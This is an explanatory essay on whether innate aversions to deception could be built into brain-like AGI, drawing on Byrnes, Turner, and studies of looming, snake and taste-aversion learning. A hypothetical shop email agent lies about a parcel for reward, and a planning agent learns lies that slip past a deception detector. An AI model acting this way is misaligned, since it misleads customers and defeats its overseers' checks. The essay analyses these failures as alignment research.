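# How innate aversions to deception and other abstract harms could be built into brain-like AGI

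## The parts of a brain-like AGI and the problem of abstract harms

Animals react to some things without having learned to. A person's flinch at a snake-like shape may be such a reaction, because a fixed circuit in the brain could detect the visual features of a long, curved body. The unease that many people feel after lying by email is harder to explain this way. A false email and a true one can contain exactly the same words. An email is a lie because of what the writer believed and wanted the reader to believe, which the senses cannot detect.

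Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that uses learning and motivation algorithms similar to those of the human brain. It would learn its picture of the world from experience, but its rewards and aversions would come from code that programmers wrote in advance. To make it dislike deceiving or hurting people, programmers would have to express that dislike in terms this code could use, and nobody knows how to do that. Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, set out the problem in an online series in 2022. He announced a substantial revision in January 2026, in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*.

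### Learning and steering

Byrnes divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch and parts that don't. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes (2026) defines a part as learning from scratch if its outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. A neural network that starts from random weights meets this definition, and so, trivially, does a blank flash drive.

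He puts more than 90 per cent of the human brain's volume in this category and calls it the Learning Subsystem. It includes the whole cortex (with the hippocampus and part of the amygdala), the striatum (broadly defined to cover the nucleus accumbens and another part of the amygdala), and the cerebellum. The rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Its circuits are genetically specified and work from birth. They run innate reactions and send the Learning Subsystem the signals it learns from, including reward. The Steering Subsystem also has its own sensory processing. In mammals, a brainstem structure called the superior colliculus processes vision separately from the visual cortex, with hardwired detectors for simple patterns.

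The division between a learning cortex and an innate Steering Subsystem is not absolute. The cortex starts without content, but its learning rules, large-scale wiring and settings such as learning rates are innate. The Steering Subsystem also changes a little. For example, a mouse that keeps winning fights grows more aggressive because a circuit in its hypothalamus adjusts. Byrnes likens such a change to a counter in a computer program, with perhaps a single adjustable number, whereas a learning algorithm may adjust millions.

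All of this is a hypothesis, and the most contentious part concerns the cortex. Byrnes offers what he calls a "caricatured roundup" of opinion on that part, in which the likely supporters include computational neuroscientists in the connectionist tradition, such as Randall O'Reilly. He lists two groups as opponents. The first is evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules. The second is anyone who compares evolution to "pretraining", since on that view the cortex starts life with useful abilities.

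If the cortex starts out useless, whatever a newborn does well without having learned it must come from the brainstem and hypothalamus. Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex has no control over eye, face, head and limb movements at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. But experiments on infants are hard to interpret. Psychologists have disagreed for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, because flashing lights and bursts of music also make newborns stick out their tongues. A three-month-old has also had about four million waking seconds in which to learn, and some learning may begin in the womb.

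Byrnes has two more anatomical arguments for learning from scratch. The cortex looks broadly similar throughout, although its areas handle tasks as different as vision, language and planning, and a single learning algorithm with different inputs would account for that. The cerebellum contains about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals, and a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify each of their connections. If the fine wiring is random, the neurons downstream have to learn how to use the signals they receive. Both arguments make learning from scratch more plausible, but they don't rule out a few built-in exceptions, and Byrnes says he would not be surprised to find some.

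His confidence rests mostly on how many facts about the brain he has explained using the hypothesis, which is weak evidence for anyone who does not share his judgement of those explanations. A sympathetic essay in Asterisk magazine calls the theory "far from validated in its details", but cites a 2023 paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolved instincts were built into those regions, but it is less informative about whether the cortex starts without content.

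The dispute matters more for brains than for machines. If Cosmides and Tooby are right, people might be born with something like a concept of cheating, and genes could connect it directly to an aversion. A network that starts from random weights has no such concept for a programmer to connect to an aversion, whether or not infants have one.

### One decision, step by step

Byrnes thinks the brain runs a kind of model-based reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is learning from reward by trial and error, and "model-based" means the system also predicts what an action would lead to before taking it. In an actor-critic design, the actor generates possible actions or plans and the critic rates them.

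Suppose an agent of this kind answers a shop's email, and its programmers reward it for completed sales. A customer asks whether her parcel has left the warehouse, which it hasn't. The actor generates a plan to reply that it left this morning. The agent understands and predicts its surroundings using its world-model, a learned store of unlabelled concepts, which here predicts that the customer will wait patiently and the sale will go through. The critic then applies the value function, a learned estimate of how good a plan will turn out to be, and rates the plan at, say, 4. Admitting the delay rates only 1, since customers who hear of delays sometimes cancel, so the agent sends the false reply.

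The reward function differs from the value function in that it scores what is happening now. Learning consists in bringing the estimates into line with the scores. In the standard textbook version, the critic corrects itself by a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V(now) is the value the critic had assigned to the situation, V(next) is the value of the situation that followed, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts the future. Suppose the customer discovers the lie and cancels, the programmers score a lost sale at −2, and nothing further follows. Then δ = −2 + 0 − 4 = −6, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the value of such replies drops from 4 to 3.4. If she never discovers the lie and the sale brings a reward of 4, δ is zero and the value stays at 4, even though the email was false, because no term in the formula represents whether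 it was true.

Textbook rewards depend on the state of the world and on the action. In Byrnes's model of the brain, the reward can also depend on what the animal is thinking. Learned predictors take the current thought as input and send their predictions to the Steering Subsystem, which can then accept or override the critic's rating while the plan is still only a thought. Asterisk describes the brain's reward signals as the results of complex computations that can draw on learned predictors. So a reward function could in principle penalise the plan to deceive the customer before any email was sent, provided that some signal reaching the Steering Subsystem marked the plan as deceptive.

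### What makes an aversion innate

An innate aversion is a negative signal that the genes or programmers set before learning begins. Recognising when it applies may still require learning. Byrnes gives the invented example of a bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song is good but has no instructions for singing one. The bird learns to sing by trial and error, and the song is still part of its nature. Similarly, an innate dislike of lies could rely on a learned ability to recognise them.

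After enough complaints, the shop's agent would also avoid certain lies, but because it had learned to dislike them. Since this dislike depends on the consequences of lying, it would be strong where customers can track their parcels and weak or absent where they can't.

A rule works differently again. The shop might install a filter that blocks any message at odds with the shipping database. The filter would stop this particular lie and leave its rating at 4, so the agent would still stand to gain from a misleading phrase that the filter did not cover. An aversion lowers the rating of the plan itself. (If its trigger is crude, though, an aversion invites the same evasion, because a deceptive plan that fails to set off the trigger keeps its old rating.)

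Reflexes involve no rating of plans. For example, mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to a circuit for running away. The walker's flinch is also a reflex, but the bad feeling that comes with it would lead the walker to take another path the next day, once the value function had learned from it.

The case for building in an aversion to deception is clearest when lies would go undetected. An AI that knew more than its supervisors would have many opportunities to tell such lies, and an aversion learned from being caught gives the least protection against them. Byrnes also does not expect concern for others to emerge from intelligence alone. He argues that if MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model, had a reward function that always returned zero, it would produce random outputs forever and never start fighting for justice. He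 also cites high-functioning sociopaths, who in his experience can answer questions about honour and ethics correctly and remain unmoved by them. The MuZero argument is stronger than this anecdotal evidence, because an algorithm that learns its preferences from reward cannot learn any when every outcome scores the same.

Another approach is to leave the reward function alone and inspect the learned world-model for signs of bad intentions. Byrnes supports such work but doubts that it would be enough on its own. The world-model might have millions of entries to interpret, some of them as hard to put into words as a charismatic salesperson's instincts. The system would also keep learning after each inspection, and a firm that kept pausing to inspect it could lose to a competitor that didn't. An aversion built into the reward function would at least operate continuously.

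Whether anyone will need such innate aversions depends on which kind of AI gets built. Byrnes guesses that superintelligent brain-like AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could take more or less time. He regards today's large language models as a different class of algorithm, whose abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human text. Many AI researchers think such models could reach general intelligence without becoming more brain-like, and Asterisk concedes that if they are right, Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety.

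### Byrnes's dilemma

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad coined the term "symbol grounding problem" for the question of how the symbols in a thinking system connect to the things they stand for. Byrnes uses the term for the narrower question of how unlabelled learned concepts come to trigger the right innate reactions. The essay in Asterisk gives the example of the shame of making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires. In Byrnes's theory, the painful part of shame comes largely from the Steering Subsystem, which contains no representation of "scientist" or "status".

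In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, the thirteenth post of the series, Byrnes imagines that an acquaintance named Rita says something about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. A pattern of firing neurons in his cortex represents her remark. That pattern somehow has to trigger a hardwired circuit, probably in the hypothalamus or brainstem, that underlies the desire to be liked and admired.

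Byrnes's genes could not have wired those neurons to that circuit. He learned his concepts of Rita, politics and conversational hints during his life, so his genes had no way to specify in advance which neurons would represent them. A programmer would face the same problem, because two networks that start from different random weights can store the same concept in different places.

A learned predictor might well make the connection by discovering which patterns of cortical activity go with an insult. To do that, it needs enough examples and a ground-truth signal, which comes from the Steering Subsystem and which the learning algorithm treats as the correct answer. The Steering Subsystem therefore still needs a way to compute that answer. If a fixed circuit could already identify insults reliably, it could trigger the reaction by itself, and the predictor would be largely unnecessary.

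This difficulty hardly arises with food. The tongue detects sugar seconds after a bite of cake, and a predictor can learn from this that seeing cake, or just planning to buy one, precedes sweetness. No such signal follows an undiscovered lie. A customer who falsely believes that her parcel is on its way behaves just like a customer whose parcel really is, and no distinctive sensation later marks the earlier email as false. Physical harm is an intermediate case, since a victim may cry out or wince, but only someone close enough can see or hear it.

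Byrnes acknowledges that one could take the dilemma to be unsolvable and conclude that the cortex does not learn from scratch, but he rejects that conclusion. In the March 2025 version of the post, he admitted that he lacked "any great, well-researched answers" and offered only ideas about their general shape. In January 2026 he replaced this with a more confident statement that he had worked on the problem for years and had many ideas, though not a complete answer. He left the dilemma essentially unchanged. People do feel stung by remarks like Rita's, so if he is right about the cortex, the brain must get a good enough ground-truth signal from somewhere. The search for that signal has to begin with what fixed circuits can detect.

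## What a fixed circuit can and cannot recognise

Laboratory mice run for cover the first time they see a dark shape expand overhead. They have never encountered a hawk, so the circuit that detects the shape must have developed without experience of hawks. Neuroscientists studying this reaction have found that the circuit responds to something much simpler than a bird.

### From the retina to a defensive reaction

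Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, put mice one at a time into a box about half a metre square, with a computer monitor as its ceiling and an opaque nest in one corner. Each mouse had ten minutes to get used to a plain grey screen. When it next walked into the middle of the box, a black disc appeared overhead. The disc grew from 2 degrees of visual angle, about the width of a thumb at arm's length, to 20 degrees in a quarter of a second, and stayed at that size for another quarter. The display repeated this fifteen times, with half-second pauses. Most of the ten mice ran to the nest, and three set off in under 250 milliseconds, before the disc had finished growing. The mice that didn't run froze, often until the display ended.

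Yilmaz and Meister then varied the display to see which features mattered. No mouse escaped within a second when the disc was white, when a disc of constant size simply darkened, or when a white disc shrank, so that its dark edges moved inward. A growing black disc on a screen below the floor had no effect. Of the speeds tested, from 0.35 to 350 degrees per second, only 35 degrees per second produced escapes within a second. A moving pattern behind the disc made such escapes rarer. The trigger, whether it comes from a diving hawk or a disc on a monitor, is therefore a dark edge that spreads outward at a certain speed, in the upper part of the view, against a still background.

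Each comparison used only ten mice, and the selectivity was partial, since some mice also fled from the other displays, though later and less often. The reaction also changed when the laboratory moved from Harvard to Caltech during the study. At Harvard, every mouse fled and none froze. Yilmaz and Meister suspect that differences in housing had altered the animals' internal state.

The signal starts in the retina, which in mice contains about 20 circuits, each computing a different feature of the scene. Yilmaz and Meister inferred from the control displays that the looming signal comes from cells that respond briefly to darkening. One candidate, the W3 cell, is most common in the part of the retina that looks upward, and it stops responding when the whole background moves. All the candidates connect to the superior colliculus. But Yilmaz and Meister did not record from these cells, and they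 acknowledge that the selectivity might arise later in the pathway.

In the mouse superior colliculus, neurons near the surface respond to many kinds of display, each within its own small patch of the visual field. According to the review *The Superior Colliculus* (2022), deeper neurons respond selectively to looming shapes wherever they appear, and respond less as a shape becomes familiar. The colliculus then excites the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region that launches an escape once its input passes a threshold, according to *Genetic activation of ERK2 recapitulates core neurodevelopmental features of Rasopathy syndromes* (2025). That study found that mice with a mutation in a single gene overreacted to looming discs, so such a mutation can evidently make the whole system more reactive.

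*Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli* (2018) reports that escape and freezing use separate pathways out of the colliculus. According to the review *The neural circuits of innate fear* (2016), stimulating the colliculus produces defensive behaviour and damaging it weakens that behaviour, so the colliculus helps produce the response as well as registering the threat. *I'll take the low road* (2015) describes a connection from the colliculus to the ventral tegmental area, whose dopamine neurons reach part of the striatum, and two routes from the colliculus to the amygdala. A hardwired detector can therefore send its output to circuits that learn, as well as trigger a reflex.

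A reaction can be innate without working from birth. *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice* (2022) reports that eleven of twelve mice aged 16 days, a few days after their eyes had opened, did not run from the disc, although four froze. The circuit may need time to mature. A few days of sight also leave some room for experience to contribute.

### Snake-responsive neurons in monkeys

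A snake is harder to recognise than a growing disc, because it may be coiled or stretched out, half hidden or in the open. In *Pulvinar neurons reveal neurobiological evidence of past selection for rapid detection*, Van Le, Isbell and colleagues (2013) searched two Japanese macaques for neurons that respond selectively to snakes. They recorded from 745 neurons in the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that receives signals from the superior colliculus and connects to the amygdala. The monkeys viewed 16 images: four each of snakes, monkey faces, monkey hands and simple shapes such as a star.

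Only 105 neurons responded to any of the images, and the team tested 91 of these with the full set. Snakes produced the strongest response in 37 of the 91, faces in 26, hands in 17 and shapes in 11. Among the fast-responding neurons, the response to snakes began after 55 milliseconds on average, earlier than the response to anything else. Blurring the snake photographs made little difference. Removing the coarse information and keeping the fine detail weakened the response, and so did cutting a photograph into 64 pieces and shuffling them. The neurons therefore seem to respond to a rough overall form. Van Le and colleagues, who include the anthropologist Lynne Isbell, took the results as support for her Snake Detection Theory, which holds that the danger from snakes shaped the evolution of primate vision.

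Four photographs are a narrow basis for a claim about snakes. The definition of a snake neuron was also generous, since every neuron had to be classed as preferring one of the four categories. Snake-preferring neurons outnumbered face-preferring ones, but the difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The only other animals in the set were monkeys, so the same neurons might have responded equally well to a lizard or a hawk. *Neuronal mechanism of innate rapid processing of threating animacy cue in primates* (Setogawa, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2024), a later study from the same laboratory, tested that possibility and reports that amygdala neurons responded faster and more strongly to snakes than to birds of prey or carnivores. This answers the objection for the amygdala but not directly for the pulvinar.

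The images were also not new to the monkeys, which had learned to tell them apart for a reward of juice before the recordings. This training covered every category, so it does not obviously explain a preference for snakes. Van Le and colleagues say only that they believe the monkeys had never encountered a real snake. *Snakes elicit specific neural responses in the human infant brain* (2020) reports that infants of 7 to 10 months, who have had little chance to learn about snakes, also show larger brain responses to snakes than to frogs or caterpillars. But those responses appeared mainly over the visual cortex at the back of the head, so they reveal little about fixed circuits underneath it.

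Low-level features such as contrast, rather than a snake's shape, might explain such preferences. In *Are Humans Prepared to Detect, Fear, and Avoid Snakes?*, Coelho, Suttiwan and colleagues (2019) object that most studies of snake detection did not control for these features. They also cite an experiment in which people found pictures of modern threats such as guns faster than pictures of snakes. Humans did not evolve a gun detector, so rapid detection alone cannot prove that a detector is innate.

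Van Le and colleagues matched their photographs for brightness and size, and the effect of shuffling suggests that texture alone was not enough to produce the neurons' response. In people, however, texture alone has an effect. *Snake scales, partial exposure, and the Snake Detection Theory* (Van Strien and Isbell, 2017) found that close-ups of snake skin produced a larger electrical response in the brain than close-ups of lizard skin, and that lizard skin produced a larger response than bird plumage. Setogawa and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear which features of a snake matter.

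Newer evidence casts doubt on whether the retina's direct connection to the colliculus is enough to drive visual responses in primates. In mice most of the retina's output neurons connect to the colliculus, but in primates only 5 to 10 per cent do. Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2026), in *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input*, recorded from 115 visually responsive neurons in the colliculi of two rhesus macaques while temporarily silencing the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the retina to the visual cortex. The neurons' average response to an image fell from 43.3 to 0.8 spikes per second, and responses to looming patterns disappeared. Neurons that normally fire before eye movements continued to do so, so the colliculus was still working and had lost only its visual input. In the one session when Katz and colleagues silenced all of the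 primary visual cortex representing the image, the responses fell by 95 per cent.

A fast response doesn't prove that the signal bypassed the cortex. *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus* (Yu, Katz and colleagues, 2023) found that collicular neurons distinguish faces from other objects within 50 milliseconds, with about 80 per cent accuracy, but that this ability also depends on the relay to the cortex. The pulvinar, too, receives strong input from the cortex. *Monkey Pulvinar Neurons Fire Differentially to Snake Postures* (Van Le, Isbell and colleagues, 2014) reported that pulvinar neurons respond differently to snakes in striking postures. *The Saliency of Snake Scales and Leopard Rosettes to Infants* (2021) objects that such responses could come from areas of the cortex that recognise complex shapes. This objection is more plausible for finer distinctions.

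Still, none of these studies silenced the cortex and then recorded from the pulvinar while showing the monkeys a snake, and the pulvinar also receives some input directly from the retina. And the colliculus does seem to matter for caution around snakes. Infant capuchin monkeys with a damaged colliculus took food lying next to a rubber snake, while undamaged monkeys held back even after 12 hours without eating. But as the review *Fast Detector/First Responder* (2017) points out, this does not show that the colliculus treats snakes differently from other threats.

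The findings of Katz and colleagues complicate Byrnes's division of the brain, in which the cortex learns from scratch and the colliculus contains hardwired detectors. If primate detectors depend on the visual cortex, part of their input comes from a learning system. They could still be innate if the first stages of cortical vision develop similarly enough in every animal for a fixed circuit to rely on them. The monkey recordings are compatible with this, but they are much weaker evidence for an innate snake detector than the mouse experiments are for an innate looming detector.

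### False alarms and misses

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes thinks innate visual detectors pick up fairly simple patterns of blobs and motion, and are far less capable than a modern image classifier. A circuit that evolved because of venomous spiders would also give false alarms for centipedes and harmless spiders, and it would miss a venomous spider that had an unusual shape and sat still.

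Wild monkeys both raise false alarms and miss real threats. According to Coelho and colleagues, young white-faced capuchins give alarm calls at a wide range of harmless animals, and Campbell's monkeys called at the Gaboon vipers they knew but not at unfamiliar black mambas. These calls depend partly on learning, so they don't show how an innate detector performs on its own. Even in flat country with little vegetation, human observers with over 20 years' experience missed more than three quarters of the snakes above ground around them.

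A detector can usually reduce misses by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. If a mouse's periaqueductal grey had a lower threshold for launching an escape, the mouse would flee from more hawks but also from more harmless shadows. The best threshold depends on how much harm each error does and how common the danger is.

Suppose a walker's snake detector fires at 90 per cent of the snakes he glimpses and at 5 per cent of everything else, and that one glimpse in a hundred contains a snake. Ten thousand glimpses then divide as follows:

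| | Detector fires | Detector stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No snake | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct, or about 15 per cent. The detector correctly ignores 95 per cent of sticks and shadows, but they outnumber snakes 99 to one, so the remaining 5 per cent cause 495 false alarms.

For a flinch this is good enough. The walker flinches 585 times and avoids 90 snakes, so the flinch pays for itself as long as stepping on a snake is more than six and a half times as bad as flinching at a stick. (This assumes that flinching works. Coelho and colleagues note that most strikes take less than a tenth of a second, while people need about four tenths to press a key in response to a picture of a snake. The alarm helps only if it comes when the snake is still more than a step away.)

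If a deception detector in the shop's email agent had the same error rates, and one draft in a hundred were deceptive, blocking every flagged draft would stop 90 deceptive drafts and 495 honest ones out of every 10,000. Ten deceptive drafts would still go out. For nine out of ten alarms to be correct at the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one honest draft in a thousand, roughly a fiftieth of its current level.

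If the alarm were used as a penalty in the reward function, about 85 per cent of the penalties would fall on honest drafts, and the agent would learn to avoid whatever those drafts had in common. For instance, if the detector often flagged apologies, the agent might stop apologising for delays.

The miss rate would also rise above 10 per cent. Snakes evolve camouflage only over many generations, but a planning agent can try thousands of phrasings and keep the ones that earn the most reward. If some lies get past the detector and sell more goods, training will make those lies more common. The detector could therefore do badly on the lies an agent learns to tell, even if it did well on a fixed sample.

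### Turner's argument from neural addresses

All this assumes that a deception detector exists. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that genes almost certainly could not build one for people. He developed the argument partly in response to Byrnes's work on symbol grounding. He begins with a programmer who wants an AI to value trees. The programmer can't write code in advance that reads out how many trees the AI believes there are, because nobody knows before training where or how the network will represent a tree.

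Turner thinks the genome is in the same position. Genes can wire a fixed circuit only to an input whose location, or "neural address", is predictable before the animal has learned anything. Sensory signals meet this condition, so genes could, for example, connect a detector for cute faces to the output neurons of the retina and have it release reward.

Learned concepts do not meet it, in Turner's view, for much the same reason that Byrnes gave in the case of Rita's remark: if the cortex learns from scratch, experience determines which neurons come to represent death. Turner adds that even the broad area that processes language varies from person to person. (He regards learning from scratch as sufficient for his argument but not necessary, so a few built-in exceptions would not refute him.)

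If those premises hold, genes cannot specify a circuit that fires when someone is thinking about death and stays silent otherwise. They also cannot specify one for thinking about cheating on a partner, or for suspecting that another person is running a scam. An innate aversion to deception would seem to need a detector similar to the last two.

Genes help build the whole adult brain, including whichever neurons end up representing death, just as a programmer who chooses a training algorithm helps produce a network's concept of a tree. Turner denies only that this gives genes a ready-made detector for the concept. Genes could still influence how people feel about death indirectly, such as through rewards that shape what people learn. How much the argument rules out depends partly on where one draws the line between direct and indirect influence.

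Turner presents a trilemma in which at least one of three things must be true: the genome solved the problem by a method that AI developers could also use, it solved the problem by a method they could not copy, or it cannot directly access the vast majority of interesting thoughts and concepts. He favours the third option, and thinks either the first or the third would be enormous news for AI alignment. If evolution found a usable method, researchers could look for it in the brain. If the genome cannot access such concepts, most people came to care about others without an innate detector for thoughts about people, and AI developers might manage without one too. That would help only if someone could work out which simpler rewards and learning rules had the same effect.

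Turner initially gave a 4 per cent chance that the genome reaches several interesting mental events, and raised it to 8 per cent after talking to Richard Ngo, another AI researcher. In August 2022 he lowered it to 3 per cent, partly because of an old dispute about animal behaviour. Konrad Lorenz had regarded the pecking of newly hatched chicks as innate. In the 1950s Daniel Lehrman replied that calling it innate explained nothing, and cited research by Zing-Yang Kuo that traced pecking to movements the chick makes inside the egg.

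Lehrman's point is a good reason to ask how a behaviour develops before calling it innate, but it is much weaker evidence about concepts. A chick's pecking could develop from its movements in the egg whether or not its genes can locate anything in its world-model, so the drop from 8 to 3 per cent seems large if it rests mainly on Lehrman's point.

### Do learned concepts have predictable addresses?

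Turner considers one way the genome might get around the problem. Perhaps every brain learns its concepts in a similar order and arranges them similarly, with edges in the primary visual cortex, shapes somewhere beyond it, and the concept of a person at a reliable position relative to both. Genes could then connect a circuit to that position.

Turner objects that people blind from birth develop dramatically different functional areas in the brain, so the circuit would connect to the wrong place. If people cared about others mainly because of this circuit, people born blind would lack an important source of that concern. Turner concludes that the circuit either isn't an important cause of caring about others or, more likely, doesn't exist. He admits that evolution might have found a way to detect thoughts about people without checking a location, but considers this implausible.

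The case of blind children counts against a single circuit that depends on normal vision, but it doesn't rule out genes providing several circuits with different inputs. A blind child could then come to care about people through voices and touch.

Some learned functions also appear to develop in similar places in different people's brains. In most people, a patch on the underside of the temporal lobe, the fusiform face area, responds more to faces than to other objects. People who can read have another patch nearby, usually in the left hemisphere, that responds to written words and is in much the same position whichever script they read. In people blind from birth, reading Braille activates roughly the same patch.

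Written words are an especially useful test because writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for evolution to have set aside a place for it in the brain. The position of the area that recognises them must follow from older features, such as which parts of the visual cortex handle fine detail and which are well connected to areas for spoken language. Byrnes's hypothesis can accommodate this because it treats the large-scale wiring of the cortex as innate, so a function can be entirely learned and still have a roughly predictable location.

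So Turner's premise is too strong for regions of cortex but more plausible for individual neurons. Two people might store the concept of death within the same few millimetres of cortex but represent it with different neurons, alongside neurons that represent many other things. A fixed connection to that patch could detect activity there but not identify what was active. A connection to the face area could help distinguish a face from a chair, but would do little to distinguish a friend from an enemy. Such connections might be enough for a crude, error-prone alarm.

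Deception is harder for a fixed circuit to recognise than faces or words, because it has no characteristic look that would lead one part of the visual cortex to specialise in it. The nearest equivalent may be a region around the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, which becomes active when people think about what others believe and is in broadly the same place from person to person. Lying usually requires such thoughts, but so do teaching, joking and breaking bad news gently. A circuit that treated activity there as a sign of deception would raise false alarms in much ordinary conversation.

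Unlike the genome, AI developers can wait until a network has learned a concept such as deception, locate it in the network, and then connect it to an aversion.

### Signals from the body

A reviewer commenting under Turner's essay calls it influential but confused. Animals had circuits for controlling their bodies long before they had a cortex. The reviewer thinks evolution tied the newer brain areas to these older circuits through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. The newer areas learn partly by predicting bodily signals, so their concepts are connected to the old circuits from the start, and the genome needs no separate method for finding those concepts. The reviewer says anyone can test this, because merely thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off the body's old fear reactions.

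Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this mechanism, and conceded that the genome might have more access than he had thought. But he questioned whether anyone knows that this access extends to abstract concepts, and asked for evidence.

The reviewer's example of the armed stranger shows that a learned concept can trigger an innate reaction, but not that genes can determine which concepts do so. It is therefore compatible with Turner's argument. Genes could specify the fear reaction and a rule for learning to predict it, while experience determines which thoughts come to predict it. Learned predictors in Byrnes's model work in much this way.

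That choice is what makes an aversion to deception difficult to build. If a practised liar's undiscovered lies have mostly brought him money and approval, his brain will have learned to predict pleasant sensations when he lies.

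## Preparedness and the learning of fears

Genes might make some fears easier to learn than others, even if they cannot specify which thoughts will frighten an animal. The psychologist Martin Seligman proposed this in two papers, from 1970 and 1971. He thought that evolution had left animals prepared for some associations, unprepared for others, and "contraprepared" for those they learn only with great difficulty, whereas most learning theorists at the time assumed that an animal could connect any cue it noticed with any outcome about equally well. Seligman (1980) restated the three-part classification when he looked back on the theory.

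The 1971 paper applied preparedness to phobias. People often have phobias of snakes or heights but rarely of electric sockets, although sockets are the more common danger in a modern home. *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* (Öhman and Mineka, 2001) cites three studies of 206 patients in London, Sri Lanka and Scotland. Raters scored each phobia from 1 to 5 by how dangerous its object would have been before modern technology, and most phobias scored 4 or 5. Another possible explanation is that people use sockets every day without coming to harm, and harmless experience with a thing makes it harder to learn to fear it later.

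Seligman predicted that animals should learn prepared associations fast, often from a single experience. These associations should also resist extinction, the fading of a learned reaction when its cue recurs without the expected outcome. Finally, reasoning should have little effect on them, so telling someone with a snake phobia that the snake is harmless would do little good.

### Innate fear and innate readiness

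Mice flee from an expanding dark disc the first time they see one, but some rhesus monkeys have to learn to fear snakes. Öhman and Mineka report that monkeys caught in India were intensely afraid of snakes, while monkeys raised in a Wisconsin laboratory were not afraid until they watched a frightened monkey. Their fear reached its full strength after eight minutes of watching and had not weakened three months later, although they had seen no snakes in between. Since these monkeys learned the fear itself, only their readiness to learn it could be innate.

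In *Innateness in Mind*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers uses "innate" to mean "unlearned", and a readiness to learn can be innate in this sense. He also warns against equating "innate" with "unalterable". For example, bitter tastes are unpleasant from the start, but people can come to enjoy them. Experience may therefore remove an innate aversion, and learned aversions may last for life.

Öhman and Mineka suggest why evolution might favour a readiness to learn a fear over a fully innate one. An innate response can be efficient against a danger that stays the same over many generations, such as choking. Predators vary from place to place, and an animal that learns which of them to avoid doesn't waste time running from the rest. But learning about a cobra by trial and error is often fatal, so it is much safer to learn by watching a frightened companion.

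Human infants seem more like the laboratory monkeys than the mice. In a 2019 review, the developmental psychologists Vanessa LoBue and Karen Adolph challenged the view that infants have early fears of snakes, spiders, heights and strangers, arguing that the behaviour behind this view is a mixture of reactions that depend heavily on context and learning. Infants' brains respond more strongly to snakes, but that doesn't mean infants are afraid of them.

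### Taste, illness and shock

The clearest evidence for prepared learning comes from rats and has little to do with phobias. According to *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015), the psychologist John Garcia was studying low doses of radiation when he noticed that irradiated rats drank less from the plastic bottles in the radiation chamber, but not from the glass bottles in their home cages. He suspected that the rats had connected a slight taste of plastic with feeling ill.

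Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, gave rats saccharin-sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise at each lick. Radiation or a lithium injection then made some of the rats ill, while others received a shock to the feet. After several such trials, the rats encountered the taste separately from the light and noise. Those that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the reverse.

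The results suggest that rats are predisposed to learn particular pairings of cue and outcome. If rats simply noticed tastes more easily than lights, the shocked rats would also have avoided the taste more. If illness were simply a stronger punishment than shock, it would have produced a greater aversion to both cues. Garcia, McGowan and colleagues (1968), in *Cues*, found the same pattern with food pellets. Rats connected the pellets' flavour with illness and their size with pain.

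Neither experiment had control groups, so the rats might not have learned any association. Shock could have made them wary of lights and noises for a while, and illness could have made them wary of tastes. Michael Domjan and Van Miller found in 1981 that such effects exist but are brief. Shock immediately before the test made rats avoid an unfamiliar light or noise, but shock five minutes earlier had no effect.

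Domjan and Miller then designed an experiment whose results these effects could not explain. Each rat had a single trial, in which it licked a spout that produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin and then received lithium, a shock or a harmless injection. A day later, the shocked rats received lithium and the lithium rats received a shock, so both groups had experienced both. On the sixth day, rats almost completely avoided a light that had preceded shock and a taste that had preceded illness. They showed no sign of having learned to associate the light with illness or the taste with shock.

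A simple learning rule can express this readiness:

ΔV = α(λ − V)

Here V is the strength of the association, λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The part in brackets is a prediction error, like the critic's δ in the shop's email agent, and each trial closes a fraction α of the gap between V and λ. In a prepared association, α is high. If λ is 1 and V starts at 0, three trials at α = 0.5 bring V to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875. At α = 0.1, three trials bring it only to 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271, and V doesn't pass 0.875 until the twentieth trial.

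In the best-known version of this rule, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, the learning rate is the product of one number for the cue and another for the outcome. No such product can reproduce Garcia and Koelling's results. Rats learn about taste faster than about light when the outcome is illness, so taste would need the higher number. But then rats would also learn about taste faster when the outcome is shock, and they don't, so α has to depend on the pairing of cue and outcome.

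### Monkeys watching frightened monkeys

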